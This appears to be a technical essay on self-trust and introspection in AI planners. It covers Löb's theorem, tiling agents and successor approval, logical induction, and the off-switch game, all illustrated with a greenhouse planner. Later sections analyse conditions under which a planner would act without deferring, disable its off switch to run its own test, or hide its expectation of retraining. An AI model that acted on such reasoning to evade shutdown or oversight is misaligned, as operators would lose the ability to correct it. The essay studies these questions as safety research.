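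An analyst should write down which beliefs an argument uses before arguing about introspection. Suppose the operators believe that the planner expects to be retrained, the planner believes that they believe this, and it therefore predicts that they will watch the watering schedule. These beliefs are all alternating, so the analyst can leave out axioms 4 and 5 without losing any conclusion. But if the argument involves the planner trying to hide its expectation, the analyst has to explain how the planner comes to believe that it has that expectation. The theorem also assumes closure throughout, so it doesn't show whether a planner with limited time will complete the reasoning.

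Leaving the axioms out also makes more situations possible. If both axioms hold, every formula is equivalent to an alternating one, so an analyst can look only at alternating formulas without missing anything. Without the axioms, two situations can match on every alternating formula and still differ in what the planner believes about its own beliefs. Ding and colleagues mention that this could matter when twins play a game against each other, since each twin has a reason to introspect to predict the other. A planner that has to predict a copy of itself is in much the same position.

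## Trusting one's own beliefs

Self-trust is the belief that what one believes, or will come to believe, is true. A planner assumes this when it relies on a conclusion it reached yesterday, or on one that a copy of it will reach tomorrow. It trusts itself about a single statement φ if it believes "if I believe φ, then φ", written B(Bφ → φ). It has general self-trust if it believes this about every statement.

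A planner that satisfies closure and positive introspection, and can reason about its own sentences, can't have general self-trust without believing contradictions. An analyst might overlook this and grant general self-trust to any sensible planner, because it sounds harmless. The limit matters most when a planner has to judge a successor. Suppose the greenhouse operators offer to replace the planner with a faster one that has the same goal and reasons in the same way. The faster planner would presumably get a larger harvest, so by the usual arguments the present one will welcome the change. But to conclude that the change is good, the present planner has to believe that the new one's conclusions will be true.

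### A sentence that refers to itself

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then φ". English can form such a sentence with the word "this", as in "If I believe this sentence, then the tank is full." Formal languages have no such word, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to do without it. He gave each sentence a number, so that statements about numbers could describe operations on sentences, such as copying one sentence into a gap in another. A sentence can then describe steps that produce that same sentence. Programmers use the same trick to write a program that prints its own code.

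If a planner can do basic arithmetic and can describe its beliefs as beliefs in particular sentences, then for any sentence φ it can form a sentence ψ and prove that ψ is equivalent to Bψ → φ, where Bψ means that the planner believes ψ.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved his theorem about provability in arithmetic in 1955, and Raymond Smullyan extended it to belief in 1986. In the derivation below, ↔ means "if and only if". Only step 8 is an assumption about this particular planner's beliefs.

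| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ) | The self-referential sentence |
| 2 | B(ψ → (Bψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | Bψ → B(Bψ → φ) | Axiom K, from 2 |
| 4 | Bψ → (BBψ → Bφ) | Axiom K, from 3 |
| 5 | Bψ → BBψ | Axiom 4 |
| 6 | Bψ → Bφ | From 4 and 5 |
| 7 | B(Bψ → Bφ) | Necessitation, from 6 |
| 8 | B(Bφ → φ) | Assumption: the planner trusts itself about φ |
| 9 | B(Bψ → φ) | Axiom K, from 7 and 8 |
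| 10 | Bψ | From 9 and the self-referential sentence, by necessitation and axiom K |
| 11 | Bφ | From 6 and 10 |

A planner of this kind that trusts itself about φ already believes φ. If it believes "if I believe the tank is full, then it is full", it must also believe that the tank is full, whether or not it has looked at the gauge. If it trusted itself about every statement, it would believe both that the tank is full and that it isn't.

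If φ is a contradiction, step 8 becomes the planner's belief that its own beliefs are consistent. By step 11, a planner that believes this also believes a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restated for belief. A consistent planner that meets the conditions therefore can't believe that it is consistent, let alone that it is always right.

The planner can still trust itself about anything it already believes, since "if I believe the tank is full, then it is full" follows trivially from "the tank is full". According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. That leaves out the useful cases, which concern conclusions the planner hasn't reached yet. (Lacking self-trust isn't the same as distrusting oneself, however. The planner need not believe that any of its beliefs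 are false.)

The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, show how close a system can come to proving its own consistency. For each finite list of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the list is consistent. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC can prove the consistency of the axioms used in any one proof. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent.

### Approving a successor

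Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered agents that act only when they can prove that the action will achieve their goal. If the greenhouse planner and its proposed replacement both follow this rule, the difficulty arises as follows:

1. The new planner will take an action only if it has proved that the action leads to a good harvest.
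2. Before approving the replacement, the present planner has to prove that whatever the new one does will lead to a good harvest.
3. To do this without predicting each action, it needs to prove a statement of the form "if the new planner proves that this action leads to a good harvest, then it does" for every action the new planner might take.
4. Both planners use the same axioms, so each of these statements expresses self-trust.
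5. By Löb's theorem, the present planner can prove such a statement only if it can already prove that the action in question leads to a good harvest.

The present planner would have to verify every possible action itself, which defeats the purpose of having a better successor. It can't avoid this by proving that the new planner will never prove anything false, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which says that a theory of trust must allow for agents that can't predict what their successors will do. Trust then has to come from abstract reasoning about the successor, the kind of reasoning that Löb's theorem obstructs.

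*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) traces the problem to endorsing every judgement another agent might make, which is harder than endorsing a particular one. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, for example by restricting which parts of a machine's code it may rewrite. The first agent then keeps control over what happens but loses some of the expected benefit of delegating.

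A planner could also choose a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose it starts with a basic theory and adds ten layers of assumptions, each stating that the theory built so far is sound. It can approve a successor with nine layers, which can approve one with eight. After ten replacements, the current planner has no layers left and can't approve a successor. However, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that allow an endless series of agents without their deductive power falling below a set level, so not every design faces this obstacle, though the simplest ones do.

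The same obstacle arises even when the planner's software doesn't change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no special access to its future self, which is just another part of its environment. If the greenhouse planner has to prove on Monday that leaving itself running until Tuesday is safe, it needs to trust Tuesday's planner.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the demand for proof because a proof about the real world has to start from assumed probabilities for different environments and for the reliability of memory, so its conclusion is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical estimate. This is a good reason to doubt that practical planners will insist on proof. Omohundro predicted that planners will improve themselves, and Löb's theorem shows that this requires a kind of trust some planners can't have.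 But an operator who relied on the theorem to prevent self-improvement would be assuming that the planner won't act on good evidence without proof.

### Ahrenbach's objection to the standard logics

S4, S5 and KD45 all include or imply axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation. Ahrenbach argues that these logics therefore fail for any agent that can think about self-referential sentences, as humans can and advanced AI systems presumably will be able to.

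The truth axiom for knowledge is Kφ → φ, so by necessitation the agent knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ. Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every φ, including contradictions. The belief logic KD45 has no truth axiom, but by axiom D the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. By necessitation, the agent believes that it doesn't believe a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe one.

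KD45 includes general self-trust. In the single-circle picture, if the planner believes φ, then φ is true in every world in the circle. So "if I believe φ, then φ" is also true in all of those worlds, and the planner believes it. An analyst who chooses KD45 because it allows false beliefs has therefore also assumed that the planner believes it has no false beliefs.

Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics, each with one operator for knowledge and one for belief. They have these features in common:

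- Knowledge satisfies axiom K, the truth axiom and necessitation.
- Belief satisfies axioms K and D.
- Whatever the agent knows, it also believes.
- Neither operator satisfies axiom 4 or 5.

The two logics differ in a condition that links belief to knowledge. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes φ doesn't also believe that it doesn't know φ. In the weaker one, it may believe that it doesn't know φ, but it can't know this. Ahrenbach rejects a stricter condition, under which an agent that believes φ always believes that it knows φ. He considers this overconfident, and it would bring back positive introspection, because an agent that believes it knows φ also believes that it believes φ.

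Both logics keep closure, so they would describe a greenhouse planner that instantly draws every conclusion about its retraining but may not believe that it has done so. This is an odd combination for a realistic model, since a real planner is more likely to have trouble with a long chain of reasoning than with a question about what it already believes.

### Why S5 is still consistent

Ahrenbach describes the standard logics as unsound, which is too strong. The axioms of S5, S4 and KD45 all hold in a model with one world and an arrow from that world to itself. No contradiction is true in that model, so none of these logics can prove one.

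They stay consistent because their language can't form ψ. Formulas in ordinary modal logic are built from basic statements using words like "not" and "if" and operators like K, and no formula can contain itself. In the one-world model, the planner knows exactly what is true. If φ is false there, a sentence equivalent to "if I know this sentence, then φ" would be true exactly when it was false, so no formula can be ψ. Ahrenbach's argument shows that these logics become inconsistent if someone adds such sentences. It doesn't show a problem with using the logics for arguments about Friday's retraining, which contain no such sentence.

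Ahrenbach anticipates this reply. Logicians often add common knowledge to these logics and define it with a sentence that refers to itself: "φ is true, and everyone knows this sentence." He suggests that if they accept this kind of self-reference, they can't exclude the kind he uses.

The two kinds behave differently, however. To find the worlds where φ is common knowledge, begin with all the worlds, and remove any where φ is false or where someone considers a removed world possible. Repeat until nothing changes. Each round can only remove worlds, so in a finite model the process must end, and the remaining worlds are those where the sentence is true. (Infinite models also have a solution, by a similar argument.)

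The same procedure fails for Löb's sentence ψ in the one-world model with φ false. If ψ is true in that world, the planner knows ψ, so "if I know ψ, then φ" is false, and ψ must be false. If ψ is false, the planner doesn't know it, so the conditional is true, and ψ must be true. The procedure alternates between true and false forever because ψ is true when the planner doesn't know it, whereas common knowledge depends only on what people do know. Common knowledge therefore gives no reason to admit ψ.

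### The knower paradox

If a logic for advanced planners must include self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach claims, then his own logics must allow a sentence κ equivalent to "I do not know κ". This is Löb's sentence with a contradiction in place of φ, and Ahrenbach uses the version about belief as an example.

1. κ ↔ ¬Kκ, because of what κ is.
2. Kκ → κ, by the truth axiom.
3. Kκ → ¬Kκ, from 1 and 2.
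4. ¬Kκ, since by 3 knowing κ would imply not knowing it.
5. κ, from 1 and 4.
6. Kκ, by necessitation from 5.

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. This is the knower paradox. The medieval philosopher Thomas Bradwardine discussed a version of it, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague rediscovered the paradox in 1960.

The derivation needs only the truth axiom and necessitation, both of which Ahrenbach's knowledge operator keeps. It does not use axiom 4 or axiom K. His proof of safety shows that one way of deriving Löb's theorem is blocked, but a shorter derivation still produces the contradiction. If his logics exclude κ to avoid this, they lose their advantage over S5, which is also consistent without sentences like κ.

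Dropping axiom 4 does help with belief, because the planner can then stay consistent even when a sentence β is equivalent to "I do not believe β." This happens in a model with two worlds, where β is true in the first and false in the second, and the planner in each world considers only the other one possible. It therefore believes β in the second world but not in the first, which makes the equivalence hold in both. Axioms K and D and necessitation all hold in this model, so the planner never believes a contradiction, although it is always wrong about β.

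Planners act on their beliefs, so the belief half of Ahrenbach's proposal could still be useful, but it doesn't work for every planner. If a planner believes exactly what it can prove from a standard set of axioms, axiom 4 is a mathematical fact about it. Proof checking is mechanical, so whenever the planner can prove φ, it can also prove that φ is provable. An analyst can't drop the axiom when describing such a planner and has to look for a different solution.

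### Levels of language

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander begins with a result by Montague that is closely related to the knower paradox. If a logic treats "is known" as a property of sentences, a few reasonable axioms make it inconsistent. Bolander sees three responses: adopt a non-classical logic, restrict the axioms, or treat knowledge as an operator, as modal logic does. He worked mainly on the second in his doctoral thesis but now prefers the third.

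The operator approach puts knowledge into levels. An agent can have knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on, but no sentence can refer to its own level. Bolander finds this psychologically realistic. Children begin to master knowledge about knowledge at around four and the next level at seven or eight, and adults seldom go beyond a third or fourth level. Limiting the number of levels makes some problems unsolvable, such as the muddy children puzzle when there are more children than levels. Bolander suspects that paradoxes of self-reference will matter more to the foundations of mathematics than to the design of agents.

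He may be right about everyday introspection, but levels help less with self-trust. "Whatever I believe is true" is about all of an agent's beliefs at once, and propositional modal logic can express it only one statement at a time. In a richer logic with levels, the planner could believe, at level two, that all its level-one beliefs are true. But that belief doesn't cover the conclusions of a successor that also reasons at level two. So the planner could approve only a successor with fewer levels, much as it could approve only one with weaker axioms.

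### Provability logic

Provability logic takes Löb's theorem as an axiom. In this logic, B means "the planner can prove", and the logic cannot include either the truth axiom or axiom D. It is consistent, and self-referential sentences of Löb's kind have solutions in it. For example, the sentence ψ is equivalent to Bφ → φ, which says that if the planner can prove φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem can also create a limited kind of trust. Suppose two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each can read the other's code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other will. Because the programs are identical, it is easy to prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. Ahrenbach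 mentions work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on such programs, and by Andrew Critch, who proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

The programs trust each other about one specific outcome that the theorem lets them prove, but neither believes that everything the other proves is true. A greenhouse planner that used provability logic still could not rule out that its own beliefs were inconsistent, so this approach would keep its reasoning coherent without giving it a general reason to approve a successor.

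### Logical induction

All these results rely heavily on certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, uses probabilities instead. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to a growing list of sentences and revises them every day, while a separate process gradually proves more sentences. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

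Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability that the inductor gives on day n to that day's sentence φₙ, and let aₙ and bₙ be two bounds that it can calculate from its prices so far. Choose any efficiently computable series of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to zero. According to the introspection theorem, there is then a series of positive errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then the inductor gives "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
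- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then it gives that statement a probability below εₙ.

These are approximate versions of positive and negative introspection. Suppose the inductor gives a sentence a 30% chance, the bounds are 20% and 40%, and the margin is 1%. If the error is already small, the inductor will be nearly certain that the probability it gives the sentence is between 20% and 40%. If that probability were 39.5%, the theorem would guarantee nothing, because 39.5% is within the margin of the upper bound.

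The inductor avoids paradoxes because its knowledge of its own probabilities is imprecise near the bounds. A paradox could otherwise arise from a sentence equivalent to "today the inductor gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the probability were well below 50%, the sentence would be true and traders could profit by buying it. If it were well above 50%, the sentence would be false and they could profit by selling it. The probability therefore approaches 50%, where the inductor can't tell which side of 50% it is on.

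Self-trust takes a similar form. Let m be a later day, and let W be a weight that depends on what the inductor will think then. W is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most some threshold pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and rises evenly in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) for a quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × W) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(W),

where ≳ means that any shortfall tends to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above 70%, it already gives φₙ at least about 70% on that supposition. (If it thinks the supposition very unlikely, both sides are close to zero and the theorem guarantees little.)

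*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs. The theorem would fail with a sharp threshold. Let φ be "on day m I will give this sentence a probability of at most 70%". If φ's later probability exceeds 70%, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor shouldn't give it 70%. The gradual weight avoids this because the inductor expects φ's later probability to be so close to 70% that W will be almost zero. The theorem is one of several about what an inductor expects of its later beliefs.

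A planner built this way could have a reason to accept the faster greenhouse controller if the controller were a later stage of the same inductor, and Löb's theorem wouldn't prevent this. But the guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. The guarantees also concern beliefs, while approving a successor requires a view about what it will do.

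### Trust between agents and their successors since 2025

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify the other agent, it wouldn't prefer to. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. The definition of trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent might trust its successor only because the list leaves out the changes it would like to make.

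Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which means taking whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided outcomes depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

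A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, and it may have good reason not to trust itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. The agent can therefore end up pressing red twice, and would gain from a modification that forced it to press green.

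Their main theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise. The agent knows the rule it will use to make later decisions but needn't know what they will be, which satisfies the Vingean principle. Each self-modification may change only one response to one situation. The agent must also either know exactly how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, or overestimate how good it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it nearly violates the principle.

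An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, its preference for a self-modification can also be at most ε, because the later steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. For an agent that learns in a suitable way, the average error over time tends to zero. The agent doesn't need beliefs about its beliefs to act on this result, since it compares its estimates directly. The result still requires statistically independent choices across situations, a weaker standard of success, or an agent that explores. A vanishing average error is also weak protection against a single irreversible mistake, because rare large errors barely affect the average.

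Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. The paper no longer treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. This is closer to the greenhouse planner's situation, since the planner might damage its controller by flooding the floor, without touching its code.

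Self-reference also limits planners that don't try to prove anything about their own beliefs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every proposed successor that is an improvement and reject all the others. For any such check, they construct a successor that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Letting the check make random choices doesn't help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time.

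A planner can avoid the problem by being cautious, since a check that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor. It can also test a limited number of candidates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues prove that this finds a successor that scores better on the limited test whenever the candidates include one. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. If the greenhouse planner tested each candidate on a simulated month, it might approve a series of controllers that each got a better harvest in that month but did more damage to the soil.

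An agent also learns little about later successors by approving the first. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tasks. The paper describes two cases with the same model, initial agent and first successor. The initial agent succeeds at one task in four, and the first successor succeeds at two in four. In one case, a later version succeeds at three in four, while in the other, no later modification helps. The initial agent cannot tell the two cases apart using anything it could measure before the first update.

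According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), safeguards face a related problem when an update changes the mechanism that selects future updates, because any guarantees about the old mechanism must be established again for the new one. The survey lists as an open question how trust can persist over long series of updates by language models.

Demski has since turned to trust between people and AI. For *Abram Demski*, his research stream in the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, he proposes modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asking when the human inductor should trust the AI one. The self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later stages.

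## Predicting what one will later believe

A planner that intends to find something out and then act on the answer relies on beliefs it doesn't have yet. One well-known safety proposal would have AI systems plan this way, by making them unsure what people want so that they have a reason to wait for a human decision and accept being switched off. The argument for it borrows from a theorem about the value of information that assumes a lot about what a planner expects of its later beliefs.

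### Knowing now that one will know later

Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can't plan just to dial it. But if they know that the combination is written on a certain piece of paper, they can plan to read the paper and then dial. The computer scientist Robert Moore analysed plans like this around 1980. Such a plan works because the person knows, when making it, that they will know the combination by the time they need it.

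*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) represents this in a Kripke model. An agent wants a closed box to be empty but doesn't know whether it is full or empty. At first the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so arrows connect them. Opening the box removes those arrows. The agent still has to plan for both worlds, because it doesn't yet know which one it will find, but it knows that it will be able to tell. The paper calls such worlds plan-time indistinguishable. Worlds that the agent won't be able to tell apart even when it carries out the plan are run-time indistinguishable.

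A plan to look and then choose works only if the planner can tell the relevant worlds apart at run time. The greenhouse planner's camera can't distinguish a gauge reading of 60 from one of 61, so the planner can't use a plan that requires one action at 60 and another at 61, however often it looks.

Bolander and Andersen prove that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a plan exists for a single agent. With several agents, no procedure can do this in every case, because the agents' knowledge of each other's knowledge can become more and more deeply nested.

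However, their model can't describe a planner that expects to see the gauge clearly but thinks it might draw the wrong conclusion. The analyst specifies which worlds an observation will distinguish, and the planner predicts its later knowledge from the same specification. An analyst needs probabilities to describe a planner that doubts its own conclusions.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

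Let V(f) be the expected utility of an act f by the planner's present beliefs, and V(f | r) its expected utility once the planner has learned result r. The theorem is

Σ P(r) × max V(f | r) ≥ max V(f),

where the sum covers all the possible results and each maximum covers all the available acts. On the right, the planner chooses one act now. On the left, it chooses an act separately for each result. It could always choose the same act for every result, so waiting can't leave it worse off on average. Waiting is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

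Suppose two horses are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and the other has a 3/4 chance if it's sunny. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast first can bet on the horse that the weather favors and expect to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2, or 25 cents.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the proof takes for granted. As in the earlier lists, "(self)" marks the premises about what the planner believes about itself:

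1. The planner maximises expected utility.
2. Looking is free, and changes neither the facts nor the available acts.
3. The planner learns exactly one of several results that exclude each other, and what it learns is true.
4. It is certain that it will conditionalize on the result. (self)
5. It is certain that it will then choose the best act by its new beliefs. (self)

Conditionalizing on r means giving each statement the probability one previously gave it supposing r. In Skyrms's example of a failure of premise 4, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act, violates premise 5.

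Several philosophers have questioned the other premises. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and consider looking first rational only as a way of doing that.

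Premise 1 can fail when an agent predicts its own later choice. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter who is fairly good at predicting choices puts $1,000 in a transparent box. She puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the subject would take the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms points out that an agent following this theory would refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because it correctly predicts that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there.

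Premise 4 is stronger than necessary. Skyrms shows that the theorem survives if the planner satisfies a condition he calls M. Let P be its present probabilities and P\* any probabilities it might later have. Then for every statement q,

P(q | my later probabilities will be P\*) = P\*(q).

This is a stricter form of the self-trust that logical inductors have in the long run. The planner only has to regard the change in its beliefs as a way of learning; it doesn't have to know how they will change. A planner that satisfies M should always accept free information.

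### Expecting to misjudge the evidence

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines what happens without this trust. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A cautious bet on either side wins or loses $1, and a reckless bet wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss, she has no reason to bet. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should give heads a 2/3 chance on the second toss and make the cautious bet on heads, which then has an expected value of 1/3 of a dollar.

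But Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she will read too much into the first toss. She would then become about 90% confident of heads and make the reckless bet. (At exactly 90%, the figure Neth uses, the two bets tie, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.) By her present standards the reckless bet would be worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10, or −2 dollars. Looking at the first toss is therefore worth

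(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Ann then does better not to look, even though the information is free, true and relevant. She violates Skyrms's condition, because on the supposition that she will later be 90% confident of heads, she now gives heads only a 2/3 chance.

Ann refuses to look because she thinks she might make this mistake, whether or not she ever would. So two planners that update equally well can react differently to the same offer of information, and an analyst who knows only how reliably they reason can't predict which will accept it.

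Neth argues that a rational agent should allow for such failures. Whether it will conditionalize is an empirical question about a physical system, which a stroke or a fault could disrupt. People also have plenty of evidence that they misjudge probabilities. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that agents will often refuse information. If ε were 1%, for example, Ann would still have good reason to look.

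### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies this reasoning to shutdown. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what the human would think of an action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the greenhouse planner is in this position and is considering a strong fertiliser. It assigns probability 0.6 to the operators valuing the result at +10 and 0.4 to their valuing it at −10. The operators know which is true.

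- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the operators will stop the planner whenever the fertiliser would be bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting or switching itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This advantage requires the human's decision to depend on the value of the action. If the off switch were triggered at random, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

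Now suppose the operators give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a general formula for this, which adds the gain from good actions that the human allows to the loss from bad ones that the human allows by mistake. (One probability is wrong in the theorem as printed but correct in its proof.) In the greenhouse it gives

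0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring therefore beats acting only if e is below 0.4.

The threshold depends on how confident the planner is. If G is the expected gain from the good case (here 6) and L is the expected loss from the bad case (here 4), deferring beats acting when e is less than L/(G + L). A planner that is 99% sure the fertiliser will be worth +10 rather than −10 has G = 9.9 and L = 0.1, so it will defer only to operators who are wrong less than 1% of the time. At the threshold, a "no" would leave the planner undecided. Above it, the planner would still think the fertiliser was a good idea after a "no", so it has no reason to let the operators stop it.

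Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar result for a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the human's probability of allowing the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human is more discerning. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the toddler, because the car has little uncertainty and the toddler is a poor judge. Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence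 warrants is less useful.

### When the planner has to act on the answer

Asking is also worth 6 − 10e if the operators are always right but the planner, which has to interpret and carry out their answer, might misunderstand it. Here e is the probability the planner gives to its later self reading a correct answer as its opposite. If e is more than 40%, the planner will use the fertiliser without asking. This assumes that the planner expects its later self to overlook the possibility of a misunderstanding. If it expected to allow for that possibility when the answer came, the answer would be noisy information, and Good's theorem would still apply.

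The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose the operators are wrong with probability 0.3 and the planner independently misunderstands them with probability 0.3. With either error alone, asking would be worth 3, more than acting at once. With both, the answer is reversed with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and asking is worth only 1.8. The planner therefore won't ask, although both it and the operators are right more often than not.

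With a physical off switch, the planner has to predict what the operators will do, but not what it will itself believe afterwards. If they cut the power, their decision takes effect however the planner would have interpreted it. But an AI system that asks permission in words and then acts on the reply relies on its own later understanding. The two arrangements are equivalent in the original game, and it is easy to treat them as equivalent elsewhere.

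Self-prediction can also give a planner a reason to disable a physical switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. With operators who are wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. Disabling the switch and running a soil test is worth 6 to a greenhouse planner that expects the test to settle the question for certain. The planner has this incentive only because it trusts what it will believe after the test, so in this case more self-trust makes it less willing to defer.

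### Neth's two reasons

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but doubt that the human's answer would reveal what the human really prefers.

Only part of the first reason concerns the agent's expectations about itself:

| Why the agent might not defer | What the doubt or difficulty concerns |
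|---|---|
| It gives extra weight to worst cases, or has imprecise probabilities | Its decision rule, not its later beliefs |
| It isn't certain that it will conditionalize | Its own later beliefs |
| It isn't certain that it will then maximise expected utility | Its own later choices |
| The human may lie, be self-deceived or answer strategically | The human |
| The agent may mishear the answer | The channel between them |

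Neth expects advanced agents to have doubts of the second kind. Real systems can at best approximate exact conditionalization because it is so hard to compute, and even approximating it is hard in the worst case. A sufficiently advanced agent would presumably realise this about itself. Neth adds that for any probability of failing to conditionalize, however small, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse information.

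None of the doubts in the first three rows matters if the human is perfectly reliable and their decision takes effect automatically. Deferring then gives the better of acting and doing nothing in every possible case, so even an agent that cares mainly about worst cases has no reason to object. An agent that must itself act on the human's decision, or whose human is fallible, has no such guarantee.

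Neth illustrates the second reason with an AI assistant called Rob, who can book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected value of 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so Rob will defer only if the chance of a misleading answer is below about 1.2%.

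This example also shows that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem still holds, since Rob loses nothing by listening. But it doesn't give him a reason to defer, because deferring removes the option of booking after she says no. This weakens the analogy between deference and the value of information that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on.

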